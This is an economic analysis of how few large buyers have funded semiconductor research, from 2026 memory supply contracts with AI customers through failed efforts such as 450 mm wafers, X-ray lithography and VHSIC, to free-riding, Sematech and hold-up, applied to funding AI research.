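Memory chips store data, and AI systems need many of them. The three main producers are Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. In the past, producers all built new factories whenever there was a shortage, and two or three years later there was a glut and prices collapsed. The AI boom brought another shortage, and this time the producers got their customers to share the risk.

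Memory makers had signed "long-term" agreements before. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says that these lasted only twelve months and amounted to a handshake, because nothing forced the customer to buy, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*. The new ones are much stricter. 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, compared the terms in August:

| Producer | Length | Customers | Prepayments | Price |
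|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five years, extended by a year each year | Five large data-centre companies signed; five AI companies close to signing | Yes; about a quarter already received | Minimum price for standard products |
| SK Hynix | Usually five years | More than ten | Vary by customer | Varies by customer |
| Micron | Mostly until the end of 2030 | Sixteen agreements, some with carmakers | $22 billion in deposits and other commitments, including $18 billion in cash | Mostly between a minimum and a maximum |

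People in the industry believe Samsung's five data-centre customers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Samsung plans to sell 60% to 70% of its memory capacity through long-term agreements. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) also gives a share of up to 70%, with terms of three to five years.

Micron's agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they don't want it. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 100 chips a year at a price between $8 and $15. If the market price falls to $5, the customer still pays $8. If it also needs only 60 chips, it still owes $800, while an ordinary buyer would pay $300 for the 60 chips. In return, it pays no more than $15 if a shortage drives the market price to $20. Mehrotra says customers can't get out of the contracts, and that even the minimum prices would give Micron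 a higher gross margin than it earned at the peak of any earlier boom.

Fourteen of Micron's sixteen agreements commit customers to spend at least $100 billion in total. Micron's customers have therefore taken on much of the risk that demand will fall, a risk that TSMC and Intel mostly carry themselves. Micron can put the $18 billion in cash deposits towards new fabs, including several it is planning in the United States, but the guaranteed sales are probably worth more to it. Mehrotra links the minimum prices directly to the return Micron can expect on long-term investment. He also says the agreements allow closer cooperation with customers on research.

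AI and cloud companies accepted these terms because they were short of memory and could not quickly get more. In June, Micron expected supply to remain tight beyond 2027 (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). AI chips can't run without memory, so a customer that has spent billions on them may find a deposit cheaper than leaving them idle. Once supply catches up, producers will find it harder to get the same terms.

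Even these contracts leave the producers with considerable risk. A take-or-pay clause protects a producer only if the customer can pay, and some AI companies depend on investors for their cash. The guarantees may also run out before the fabs have earned back their cost. If Micron started building a fab now and opened it in 2029, most of its current agreements would cover only the first year or two of production. Samsung is better protected against this because yearly extensions keep about five years of future sales under contract, as long as its customers keep agreeing to them.

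## When did money from a few buyers fail to produce the technology?

The government buyers of early integrated circuits, the chipmakers that backed EUV, and TSMC's largest customers all got the technology they were paying for. In at least five other cases since 1980, a few companies or a government backed a new chip technology and got much less. Four of those technologies never reached mass production, and the fifth effort produced working chips that few weapons used.

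### 450 mm wafers and EUV in one contract

A wafer 450 millimetres across has (450 ÷ 300)² = 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so it holds more chips, while many steps in a fab take about as long on both. Intel's chief operating officer, Brian Krzanich, said that earlier changes of wafer size had cut the cost of a chip by 30% to 40%, and he expected a similar saving this time, according to *Intel cash to speed extreme UV litho deployment*.

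Of the roughly $1 billion Intel pledged to ASML's research in 2012, about $680 million was for machines for 450 mm wafers and $320 million was for EUV. Intel's Brian Krzanich hoped to see 450 mm prototypes as early as 2015, but ASML paused the work in November 2013, sixteen months after Intel signed. EUV went into mass production in 2019, while the largest wafers in mass production are still 300 mm.

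The same supplier ran both projects under the same contract, and Intel paid towards each, so neither the supplier's skill nor the form of the deal can explain why only one succeeded. The amount of Intel's money can't explain it either, because the project that failed received twice as much.

ASML told Silicon Semiconductor that it had paused its 450 mm machines, rather than cancelled them, until it knew how many chipmakers wanted them and when. Chipmakers had good reasons to disagree about moving to 450 mm. A 450 mm fab saves money only if its owner can sell more than twice as many chips from it, which Intel, TSMC and Samsung could do much more easily than smaller companies. A new wafer size also affects nearly every machine in the fab, so dozens of suppliers would have had to redesign their products at about the same time.

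Those suppliers were paying a lot for a change that would let their customers buy fewer machines. Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and IBM had formed the Global 450 Consortium to run a pilot line in Albany, New York. According to Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips*, the consortium committed about $825 million over five years, with a little more than half from equipment suppliers, and New York State pledged another $200 million.

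Larger wafers also save the least on lithography, because the machine prints a wafer one small rectangle at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer. In an invented example, processing a 300 mm wafer costs $1,000, including $250 for lithography. On a 450 mm wafer, lithography would cost 2.25 times as much, or about $560. If the other steps cost 30% more, they would add $975, for a total of about $1,540. The wafer would hold 2.25 times as many chips, so each chip would cost 32% less. If lithography made up half of the original $1,000, the saving would be only 21%. Lithography was becoming more expensive, which weakened the case for 450 mm wafers.

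The exact cause is still uncertain. Demerjian (2013), a chip industry analyst who had heard about delays from people at the fabs, could not tell whether the trouble was technical, financial or a failure to cooperate. The comparison with EUV is also imperfect, because TSMC and Samsung put all of their research money for ASML into EUV, which left only one buyer paying for 450 mm while three paid for EUV. The lack of other buyers may have been as much a symptom of weak demand for 450 mm as a cause of the failure.

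It is unclear what happened to Intel's $680 million. A refund seems unlikely, given how firmly the contract bound Intel to pay. ASML's forecasts of customer contributions also didn't fall after the pause. It expected €16 million for the first quarter of 2013 and about €20 million for the first quarter of 2014, but both amounts were too small compared with the pledges to indicate much about the total. ASML most likely spent whatever it collected on other research.

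### X-ray lithography

For about twenty years, many engineers expected X-rays to replace ultraviolet light in chipmaking. X-rays with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre can print very fine lines, but no practical lens can focus them. X-ray machines therefore shone them through a mask held a few hundredths of a millimetre above the wafer, and the mask cast a shadow the same size as its pattern. Ordinary machines shrink the pattern by a factor of four or five, so their masks can be much coarser.

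The best source of X-rays was a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off radiation as magnets bend their path. In October 1991 AIP's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography* listed the main backers:

- IBM had spent about $100 million on an X-ray facility in East Fishkill, New York. No other US company had made an investment like it, although Motorola joined as a partner.
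- DARPA was spending $32.5 million on a ring at Brookhaven National Laboratory.
- The Department of Energy gave Louisiana State University $25 million for a ring and a building.
- Thirteen Japanese companies had a joint programme with a budget of $100 million, of which their government provided $70 million.

Hampshire Instruments, a start-up that made X-rays with a laser instead of a synchrotron ring, spent more than $100 million, much of it from government contracts, according to Chip History's *Hampshire*. The company may never have delivered a single unit of its last model. By 1997, X-ray lithography as a whole had cost about $1 billion.

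IBM's machine worked. Lesoine and Leavey (1998) reported in their review, *IBM advanced lithography facility*, that the ring was available about 99% of the time and that the facility had printed lines as narrow as 70 nanometres. Memory test chips made with X-rays came out about as well as those made with light. Lesoine and Leavey, who both worked at the facility, still considered X-rays the most likely successor to conventional lithography.

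X-ray lithography failed mainly because conventional lithography kept improving. When the research began, engineers expected light to stop working for features smaller than about 1 micron, or 1,000 nanometres. By 1991 factories were already printing below 800 nanometres with light and hoped to get below 250. Each improvement delayed the need for X-rays, and chipmakers preferred machines they already owned and understood. The hardest technical problem with X-ray lithography was making the masks, according to Semiconductor Digest's *X-ray masks report progress at SPIE*.

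Synchrotron capacity was also hard to buy in small amounts. A ring cost $20 million to $25 million and supplied about twenty printing stations, each with its own machine. A company that needed only one more station could buy a single conventional machine, but it couldn't buy just part of a synchrotron.

The American effort to develop X-ray lithography has no clear end date. A partnership of IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Lockheed Martin, with some DARPA funding, ran from 1994 to October 1997. IBM was still looking for new partners in July 1998, when Intel and its competitors were already paying for EUV. According to *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025), a start-up called Substrate has since revived the idea and raised $100 million.

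The 1991 article also mentions an alternative that seemed less promising. Small groups at Bell Labs and Sandia were using mirrors to print with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres, and even the Bell Labs researchers thought its commercial success was far from certain. That method became EUV, so the large buyers had put most of their money into the wrong kind of X-ray, although few people could have known it at the time.

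### 157 nanometre lithography

Around 2000, the obvious successor to 193-nanometre light seemed to be the 157-nanometre light of a fluorine laser, which prints finer lines. Ordinary lens glass absorbs too much of that light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride crystals. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), a history written for ASML, explains that when engineers tested prototypes, the crystals split the light and blurred the image.

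At a conference on 157-nanometre lithography in December 2001, participants discussed putting a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The ASML researcher Jan Mulkens realised that this could extend the life of the older 193-nanometre light instead. The smallest feature that a machine can print is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where *k* depends on the manufacturing process. The numerical aperture depends on how wide an angle of light the lens can use and what the light passes through on its way to the wafer. Hofman reports that water eventually let ASML raise it from 0.93 to 1.2. If a 157-nanometre machine had also had an aperture of 0.93, the three options would compare as follows:

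- 193 nm without water: 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 208
- 157 nm without water: 157 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 169
- 193 nm with water: 193 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 161

A lower number means finer lines, so passing the old light through water gave a slightly better result than switching to the new light. Chipmakers could also keep their existing masks and light-sensitive coatings. After some small experiments, ASML built its first full-size prototype with a team of about twenty people. Machine makers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on 157-nanometre light, according to estimates at the time.

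Those suppliers took most of the loss because they were relying on future orders and had no joint fund from customers like the one ASML set up in 2012. Intel dropped 157-nanometre lithography from its plans in May 2003. ASML said it remained committed to the technology and had orders from other chipmakers, according to Internet News' *Intel Skipping Over Lithography Tool Generation*. Memory makers had more reason to stay with 157 nanometres, because they needed to pack lines closer together than Intel did and doubted that 193-nanometre light could do it.

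The rest of the industry changed its mind within a year. In January 2004, more than 350 people from 120 companies met in Los Angeles and chose 193-nanometre light with water as the most likely method for 2007 and 2009. Hogan wrote in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* that 157 nanometres seemed dead because of doubts about its cost, especially the cost of making the crystals. Some work on it continued at a reduced level that August, according to *193 nm Immersion Litho Continues to Pass Industry Scrutiny* (2004), and a Japanese consortium was still installing a 157-nanometre machine.

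### The Pentagon's VHSIC programme

By the late 1970s the military had lost its early dominance of the chip market. Its newest weapons contained electronics at least ten years behind commercial products, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). To close the gap, the Pentagon launched the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme in 1980 and spent about $918 million on it over ten years.

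That is nearly $3 billion in today's money, compared with roughly $4 billion for all the integrated circuits the US government bought from 1962 to 1968. Although the Pentagon was spending a similar amount this time, it had far less influence over chipmakers because its share of the market fell to about 7% in the mid-1980s.

Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse developed the first chips, partly with their own money. Slomovic estimates that the six companies together spent about $300 million of their own. But Leonard Weisberg, who helped start the programme at the Pentagon and later became a vice president at Honeywell, wrote that Honeywell alone spent that much.

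The work cost more and took longer than planned. The US government's audit office found that the expected budget had risen from $339 million to $781 million (GAO 1985). By the end of 1984 the companies had produced about half of the 29 planned types of chip, and three of the six companies were up to 18 months behind. Early estimates were that fewer than 2% of the chips would work, at a cost of about $5,000 each. The Pentagon paid for improvements intended to bring the cost down to $500, though it expected the cost to fall to $1,500 without them.

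Getting the chips into weapons was harder than making them. The armed services nominated more than 100 systems that might use them, and the Pentagon subsidised 38 of them, at an average of $3.9 million each. Most of the developers who took the money promised only to build a prototype and compare it with one that used other chips. GAO found that few would commit to VHSIC without a subsidy. By 1988, according to Slomovic, only one system, for the F-111 aircraft, was receiving the new chips. Weapons programme managers didn't want to risk their budgets on untried parts that cost more than older ones.

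Security rules also made the chips less attractive to manufacturers. Congress wanted arms-export controls on the technology so that the Soviet Union could not copy it. Some Pentagon officials wanted to classify the whole programme, while the officials in charge of research thought this would raise costs and drive companies away. A compromise in 1986 restricted unclassified information in much the same way as secrets, but few contracts followed it. The companies wanted to bring what they had learned to the much larger commercial market, and worried that Japanese competitors would get ahead while they waited for permission.

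Intel refused from the start to take part in the VHSIC programme. Slomovic says several commercial manufacturers stayed out because VHSIC chips were too specialised and might come with security restrictions, and Intel probably had the same reasons. In 1988 Intel was about to introduce the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors, without money from the programme. General Electric and Raytheon also paid for similar chips of their own.

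VHSIC's defenders can reasonably argue that it achieved more than the F-111 suggests. Weisberg estimated that it made advanced military chips available three to five years earlier. In one Navy aircraft computer, five VHSIC chips replaced thirteen older ones and cut the cost of developing and making the chips from $2.55 million to $650,000. By 1990 more than 40 military programmes were using the chips or designing them into equipment. The most lasting result was probably VHDL, a computer language for describing circuits. It became an international standard, and commercial engineers still use it.

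Even so, the programme did not keep the military at the leading edge of chip technology. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program to ensure a safe supply of chips for weapons, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

### GlobalFoundries leaves the race

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, which it had planned to bring into volume production later that year. Its owner, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, had backed it for years. The total GlobalFoundries had spent on the process is unclear, but it had been installing two EUV machines, which alone would have cost $240 million at the 2010 price of $120 million each.

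AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* reports that the company's technology chief, Gary Patton, gave financial rather than technical reasons for the decision. In *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, he told the journalist Samuel Moore that research costs were climbing while fewer customers needed each new node. Patton expected about 75% of the market to still be at 12 nanometres or above in 2022.

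When GlobalFoundries' new chief executive, Tom Caulfield, visited customers, he found that many never intended to use its 7-nanometre process, according to SemiWiki. They also worried that it would use up the money for the older processes they depended on. GlobalFoundries didn't have enough capacity for the customers who did want 7 nanometres, and it would have had to borrow to build more, with a poor expected return.

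GlobalFoundries cut about 900 jobs, or 5% of its staff, according to Eurofound. AMD, its best-known customer for advanced processors, announced the same day that it would use TSMC to make its 7-nanometre processors, according to *And Then There Were Three* (McLellan, 2018).

### Why these projects failed

| Case | Who paid | Known spending | Buyers behind it | Result | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
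| Early integrated circuits | US government | $402 million in purchases, 1962–68 | One government, through a few contractors | Success; private buyers took the lead in 1967 | – |
| EUV | ASML, chipmakers, governments | $6–10 billion | Six in EUV LLC; three in 2012 | Success; first products in 2019 | – |
| TSMC's newest nodes | TSMC, from sales | $7.9 billion on research in 2025 | Ten customers with 78% of sales | Success so far | – |
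| X-ray lithography | IBM, Motorola, US and Japanese governments, Japanese companies | About $1 billion by 1997 | A few US companies; thirteen in Japan | No mass production; faded in the late 1990s | Better rival |
| 157 nm lithography | Mostly machine makers | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Several chipmakers, without a joint fund | Intel left in 2003; most others by 2004 | Better rival |
| VHSIC | Pentagon and its contractors | $918 million, plus contractors' money | One | Ended in 1990; slow use in weapons | Too little volume |
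| 450 mm wafers | Intel, through ASML; a consortium; New York State | $680 million pledged by Intel; $1 billion for the pilot line | One at ASML; five in the consortium | ASML paused in 2013 | Diverging interests |
| GlobalFoundries' 7 nm process | GlobalFoundries and its owner | Unclear | Few; AMD was the best known | Stopped in 2018 | Too little volume |

None of the five failed mainly for technical reasons, although 157-nanometre lithography came close. Researchers were still growing better calcium fluoride crystals in 2004, and might have solved the problem if anyone had still needed a solution. X-ray lithography and VHSIC both produced working chips.

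Most of the projects had more than one cause of failure. VHSIC suffered from low volume and also from diverging interests, since the Pentagon wanted to keep the technology within the defence industry while its contractors wanted to sell it to everyone. Intel and the memory makers disagreed about 157-nanometre lithography. Low volume and diverging interests are hard to separate in the case of 450 mm wafers, because the companies that sold fewer chips had less reason to want larger wafers.

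More money from the same buyers would have helped in only some cases. A larger subsidy could probably have kept GlobalFoundries working on 7-nanometre chips, much as Japan's government now pays for Rapidus, though it would not have brought in customers. Intel could have paid ASML to finish a 450 mm machine, but it could not have paid every other fab supplier as well. Extra money for X-ray or 157-nanometre lithography would have improved technologies that chipmakers no longer needed.

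### What success rate do these cases support?

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a strategy only by the cases that lasted long enough for people to notice them. Someone who interviews the owners of restaurants that have been open for twenty years might conclude that borrowing heavily to open a restaurant is a good idea, because many of them did it. The interviewer would miss the owners who borrowed just as much and went bankrupt. Judging research funding by EUV alone makes the same mistake. EUV is famous because it worked, and few people outside the industry have heard of the failed attempt to adopt 450 mm wafers.

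Three of the eight cases succeeded, a rate of 38%, but that number means very little. These are well-known cases, not a random sample from a complete list. Adding the three military approaches to miniature electronics that lost to the integrated circuit would lower the rate to 3 in 11, or 27%. If ASML had given up on EUV in 2012, after many years of missed forecasts, the rate for the original eight would be 25%.

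A list drawn up before the results were known would avoid much of this problem, and the 2004 meeting in Los Angeles provides one. It considered seven main contenders for the next generation of lithography, including 157-nanometre light, EUV and electron beams, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing*. Only two of the seven (29%), 193-nanometre light with water and EUV, have since become standard for making leading-edge chips.

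The seven methods were competing for the same job, and chipmakers were never going to adopt all of them, so most had to fail however much money they received. That rate therefore gives some indication of the risk of backing one method, but the industry did get finer chips. The cases suggest that a few rich buyers can easily lose most of what they spend on a particular technology. There are too few cases, chosen too selectively, to estimate the odds more precisely.

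### Did the money just move elsewhere?

The best defence of few-buyer funding is that the buyers dropped particular methods but kept making progress. Intel gave up on 157-nanometre lithography and soon put money into EUV light sources. Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor industry ready to take 193-nanometer plunge* reports that other companies were skipping 157 nanometres as well. When GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, AMD moved its orders to TSMC, and AMD's 7-nanometre processors reached customers the following year. Intel also made the 80486 without needing VHSIC.

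This is largely right, so a failed project can be a sensible expense. If several methods might work and nobody can tell which, buyers may have to fund some failures in order to find the one that works. The full cost of EUV would then include part of what the industry spent on X-ray and 157-nanometre lithography.

But buyers could move their money only because a good alternative existed. Conventional lithography still had room to improve in the 1990s, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer improved existing machines enough in 2004, and TSMC had a 7-nanometre process ready in 2018. Each company that drops out leaves buyers with fewer alternatives, and GlobalFoundries' exit left only three companies making leading-edge chips.

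No alternative replaced 450 mm wafers. Chipmakers cut costs in other ways but never got the 30% to 40% saving that Krzanich expected from a larger wafer. They could manage without it because their existing wafers still worked and customers kept buying the chips.

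## Why do buyers fund a supplier's research, and where does their money come from?

In 2012 Intel pledged three times as much for ASML's research as TSMC or Samsung did. Each company presumably compared what it stood to gain with what it would have to pay. A buyer has a reason to help fund a supplier's research if

*G* > *s* × *C*

where *G* is the buyer's own gain from having the technology sooner, *C* is the total cost of the research and *s* is the buyer's share of that cost.

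Suppose three rival chipmakers each process 1 million wafers a year. A better machine would save them $200 a wafer, and $900 million of extra research would bring it to market two years earlier. Each company would gain 1 million × $200 × 2 = $400 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $300 million and end up $100 million ahead.

### Three buyers and thirty

If the supplier will sell the finished machine to anyone, each chipmaker would prefer to let the others pay for the research. But with three buyers, none would gain by pulling out. The other two would each have to pay $450 million for a gain of $400 million, so they would refuse as well. The company that pulled out would save its $300 million share but lose its own $400 million gain.

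Now suppose there are thirty chipmakers, each processing 100,000 wafers a year. Each would gain $40 million and pay $30 million, so funding the research is still worthwhile for all of them. If one pulls out, the other 29 can cover the cost for about $31 million each and still gain more than they pay. The company that left gets its $40 million without paying, which economists call free-riding. Up to seven companies can do this before the research costs the rest more than they would gain. Every company would like to be one of the seven, but if more than seven pull out, nobody gets the machine early.

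In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups are most likely to pay for something that benefits all their members, especially if one member has much more to gain than the others. Suppose research costing $900 million would gain one chipmaker $1 billion and two others $100 million each. The first would pay the full cost if it had to, and the other two could pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Intel played a large role in the early years of EUV and pledged more than the other buyers in 2012, which fits this pattern.

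Whether buyers fund the research depends more on how much the largest ones gain than on how many buyers there are. If all thirty chipmakers were as big as the first three, any three of them could fund the research profitably, no matter how many others benefited.

Small groups of buyers still tend to spend too little on research. If another $60 million of research would save each of the three large chipmakers $40 million, it would be worth $120 million to them together. But none of them would pay for it alone, so it would happen only if they agreed to split the cost.

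The example also assumes that chipmakers keep what they save. If competition forced them to pass half the savings on to customers, each of the three would gain only $200 million, and none would pay $300 million. But lower prices can also increase sales, and TSMC seems to have had this in mind in 2012, when its co-chief operating officer, Shang-yi Chiang, said the money for ASML would help the industry control the cost of wafers and so keep Moore's law economically viable.

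### Free-riding on ASML's research

ASML's chief executive promised that the results of its 2012 programme would be "available to every semiconductor manufacturer with no restrictions", so each of the three investors was also funding research its rivals could use. SK Hynix, now one of ASML's largest customers, wasn't among the three. ASML had offered up to 25% of its shares and hoped more customers would join, but sold only 23%. It still got €1.38 billion in research pledges, as much as it had expected from selling the full 25%, so the free-riding was mostly a problem for the three investors.

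The three customers could recover some of the money through their ASML shares. If ASML made a $50 million profit on an EUV machine it sold to a chipmaker that had contributed nothing, owners of 23% of ASML would have a claim on $11.5 million of it. An investor who sold their shares earlier would still benefit if the share price already reflected such sales. ASML also based the price the customers paid for their shares on the average for the 20 trading days before the announcement, so they didn't have to pay for any rise that their own research money caused.

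### Sematech

In 1987, 14 US chipmakers and the government set up Sematech, a research consortium that tried to limit free-riding more directly. Japanese companies were taking market share from its members, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts Sematech's budget at roughly $200 million a year, of which the Pentagon's research agency paid just under half.

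Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford to join.

At first, an equipment maker that developed a product with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Equipment makers objected because they needed as many customers as they could get, and Sematech dropped the rule in 1991. Members kept the right to order new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

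Intel paid Sematech about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. But LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris in 1993, complaining that Sematech had stopped developing manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Non-members could soon buy the improved equipment too, which probably made leaving easier.

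Irwin and Klenow wanted to know whether Sematech made its members spend more or less on research. Members might have spent more if the consortium committed them all to work that each would otherwise have left to the others, or less if they no longer duplicated each other's work. For example, if fourteen companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, they spend $140 million to learn what they could have learned together for $10 million.

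Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 companies, including six that had been Sematech members, between 1970 and 1993. After allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years in the industry, they found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. Applying a typical figure of 1.4% to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, they estimated a reduction of about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. They concluded that Sematech had mainly saved its members from duplicating work. They did not think this justified a subsidy, because companies already have an incentive to share work that saves them money.

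Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems with this estimate. They could not reproduce several of the published results, and 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their own estimates still varied greatly with the method. On balance, the data suggested that members had spent somewhat less, though the amount was uncertain. They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. If two companies share the cost of early work, for example, each may be able to afford a later project that neither would have started alone.

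Until 1996, the government subsidized Sematech, so each dollar from the members bought nearly two dollars of research and *s* × *C* was about half what it would otherwise have been. According to Flamm and Wang, the members carried on after the subsidy ended and contributed more than they had before, which is the best evidence that they valued Sematech.

If Irwin and Klenow are even roughly right, only some of the money customers pool adds to total research spending. Part of the €1.38 billion that chipmakers pledged to ASML may have replaced research they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

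### Hold-up

A company can expect to gain from a deal and still refuse it, because the other side may change the terms later. Hold-up is when one side exploits the other after an investment that it can't reverse. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press:

- The owner installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day.
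- The press costs $4,000 a day to buy and install, spread over its life, and $1,500 a day to run. The owner just breaks even.
- The only other interested publisher would pay $3,500 a day.

Once the press is in place, the first publisher can find an excuse to cut its payment to just over $3,500 a day. The owner then receives almost $2,000 a day less but has no better offer. Without a second publisher, the payment could fall to about $2,500 a day before the owner would do better to move the press elsewhere.

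The owner can exploit the publisher too, for instance by faking breakdowns when the publisher has a newspaper to get out and no other printer. If both sides expect this, they will avoid specialised investments or spend money on backups they wouldn't otherwise need. The American company Fisher Body took on this kind of risk in 1919 when it greatly expanded its factories to make car bodies for General Motors, because it could not have switched quickly to supplying other carmakers (Klein, 2009, *Asset specificity and holdups*).

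ASML would have been in a similar position if it had developed 450 mm machines with its own money. Intel was the largest backer of 450 mm and would probably have been one of very few early buyers, so it could have demanded a lower price once the machines were ready. With EUV, the chipmakers had more to fear, because they would be designing their fabs around a machine that only ASML sold.

The 2012 agreement reduced both risks. Intel paid for some of the research, so ASML had less of its own money at stake, and Intel's advance orders made it harder for Intel to back out. The shares gave the customers only a little protection against high prices. If ASML overcharged its three investors by €100 million, they would own only 23% of the extra profit. Limits on the investors' votes and the size of their stakes also made it hard for Intel to use its shares against TSMC and Samsung.

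The economist Oliver Williamson compared these arrangements to an exchange of hostages, in which each side gives the other something it would lose by breaking the agreement. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) describes how they protect investments that are specialised and hard to reverse. The cash deposits from Micron's customers work in much the same way. Second-sourcing protected the US government differently, because a supplier with a competitor could not easily raise its prices once a missile depended on its chips.

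An ordinary contract offers less protection, because it can't cover everything that might happen and going to court is slow and expensive. Klein and colleagues therefore expected that when equipment was highly specialised, one company would usually own both the buyer and the supplier. ASML did this when it bought its supplier Cymer. But a chipmaker that bought ASML would have had trouble reassuring rival chipmakers, whose orders ASML needed.

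Hold-up is probably less of a danger in frontier AI research, because a developer can sell the same model to many customers and so depends less on any one of them than a specialised supplier does. Customers therefore have less need to commit money before the research begins. Those who did would face the same free-riding problem as ASML's customers, unless the developer gave them the new model earlier or on better terms than everyone else.

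### Where the money came from

ASML's customers could pay for research because they expected to sell chips, and their own customers expected to sell phones and computers. A rough calculation shows how little each person at the end of this chain has to pay. Suppose an EUV machine costs $200 million and runs 80% of the time for five years. ASML's *Strategic report* gives a speed of 220 wafers an hour for its main model, so the machine could print about 7.7 million layers at $26 each. If a wafer needs 20 EUV layers and holds 600 working phone processors, then

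20 × $26 ÷ 600 ≈ $0.87 per phone

ASML spends about 14% of its revenue on research, so about 12 cents of the price of each phone pays for the next generation of machines. This estimate assumes values for the number of layers, the running time and the machine's working life, but the cost per phone would still be small if they were wrong by a factor of three, because people buy so many phones.

For a few years, much of the money for TSMC's newest processes came from phones, which could count as a single use, but hundreds of millions of people were paying for them. The argument that slow adoption limits AI research is about how much of the economy pays, so one extremely popular product would meet that requirement as well as a thousand specialised ones.

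The government didn't need a consumer market for its early integrated circuits, because taxpayers covered the cost. But its demand grew slowly. Figures in Slomovic for semiconductors of all kinds show how far it fell behind:

| Year | Government purchases ($ million) | Other purchases ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 258 | 284 | 48% |
| 1966 | 298 | 825 | 27% |
| 1971 | 193 | 1,326 | 13% |
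| 1977 | 536 | 4,047 | 12% |

Government purchases of semiconductors doubled between 1960 and 1977, growing by 4.4% a year, while other customers' purchases grew by 17% a year. US consumer prices also roughly doubled over that time, so after inflation the government was spending about as much on semiconductors in 1977 as in 1960. Chip research effort grew by about 7% a year in the 1970s, even after adjusting for pay, so a chip industry that sold only to the government would have had to spend a growing share of its income on research.

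The other cases differ in whether they had few customers, few uses or both:

| Case | Few direct customers? | Few end uses? | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early integrated circuits, 1962–65 | Yes | Yes | Taxpayers |
| VHSIC | Yes | Yes | Mostly taxpayers |
| EUV, up to 2019 | Yes for EUV; less so for the older machines that funded it | No | Buyers of electronics; taxpayers for early research |
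| TSMC's new nodes, up to about 2022 | Fairly few large ones | No | Buyers of phones and computers |
| TSMC's new nodes since 2023 | Fairly few large ones | Increasingly AI | Buyers of electronics, cloud companies and AI investors |
| Memory deposits, 2026 | Yes | Mostly AI data centres | Cloud companies and AI investors |
| Rapidus | Yes, so far | Not yet clear | Mostly Japanese taxpayers |

### Broad demand passing through a few companies

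For EUV and TSMC's earlier nodes, the few companies that paid were passing on money from a very large number of people who bought computers and phones. If those people had been slow to buy, the companies would have had much less to spend. These cases show that an industry with few customers can fund expensive research, but they don't show that it can do so if its products have few uses. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the chip industry to argue that a few rich customers could pay for AI research.

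Only early integrated circuits and VHSIC clearly had both few customers and few uses. VHSIC had disappointing results. The integrated circuit was a great success, but the government was its main customer only while the industry was very small. Its history is good evidence that a narrow market can get a cheap technology started, but weak evidence about whether such a market can keep funding research as it becomes more expensive.

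AI developers also sell through intermediaries. A software company might pay for access to a model and build it into a product with millions of users, so a developer with few large customers might still serve broad demand. This makes AI more like EUV, but the money would then depend on those millions of users adopting the product, so the comparison would no longer support the original claim.

The reply works better as a point about timing. ASML paid for most of EUV with profits from older machines, years before any phone contained a chip made with EUV. A company with large profits from advertising or cloud computing could likewise pay for AI research long before most of the economy uses AI. It would still need to believe that customers will come eventually, and ASML had better reasons to believe this than most AI developers do. ASML's customers already bought lithography machines in large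 numbers and would clearly want a better one if it worked at a reasonable cost, while AI developers hope to sell many things that people don't yet buy in any form.

### AI money in the recent cases

Since about 2023, AI companies and their investors have paid for a growing part of the leading-edge chip industry. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* says foundries expanding to meet AI demand contributed to ASML's 2025 sales to makers of logic chips, and it links sales to memory makers to investment in memory for AI. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company first expected AI to increase demand from only a limited portion of its customers. By the end of 2025, AI was leading many kinds of customers to add capacity. In January, ASML (2026) forecast sales of at least €34 billion for the year, and by the spring it expected between €36 billion and €40 billion, according to heise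 online.

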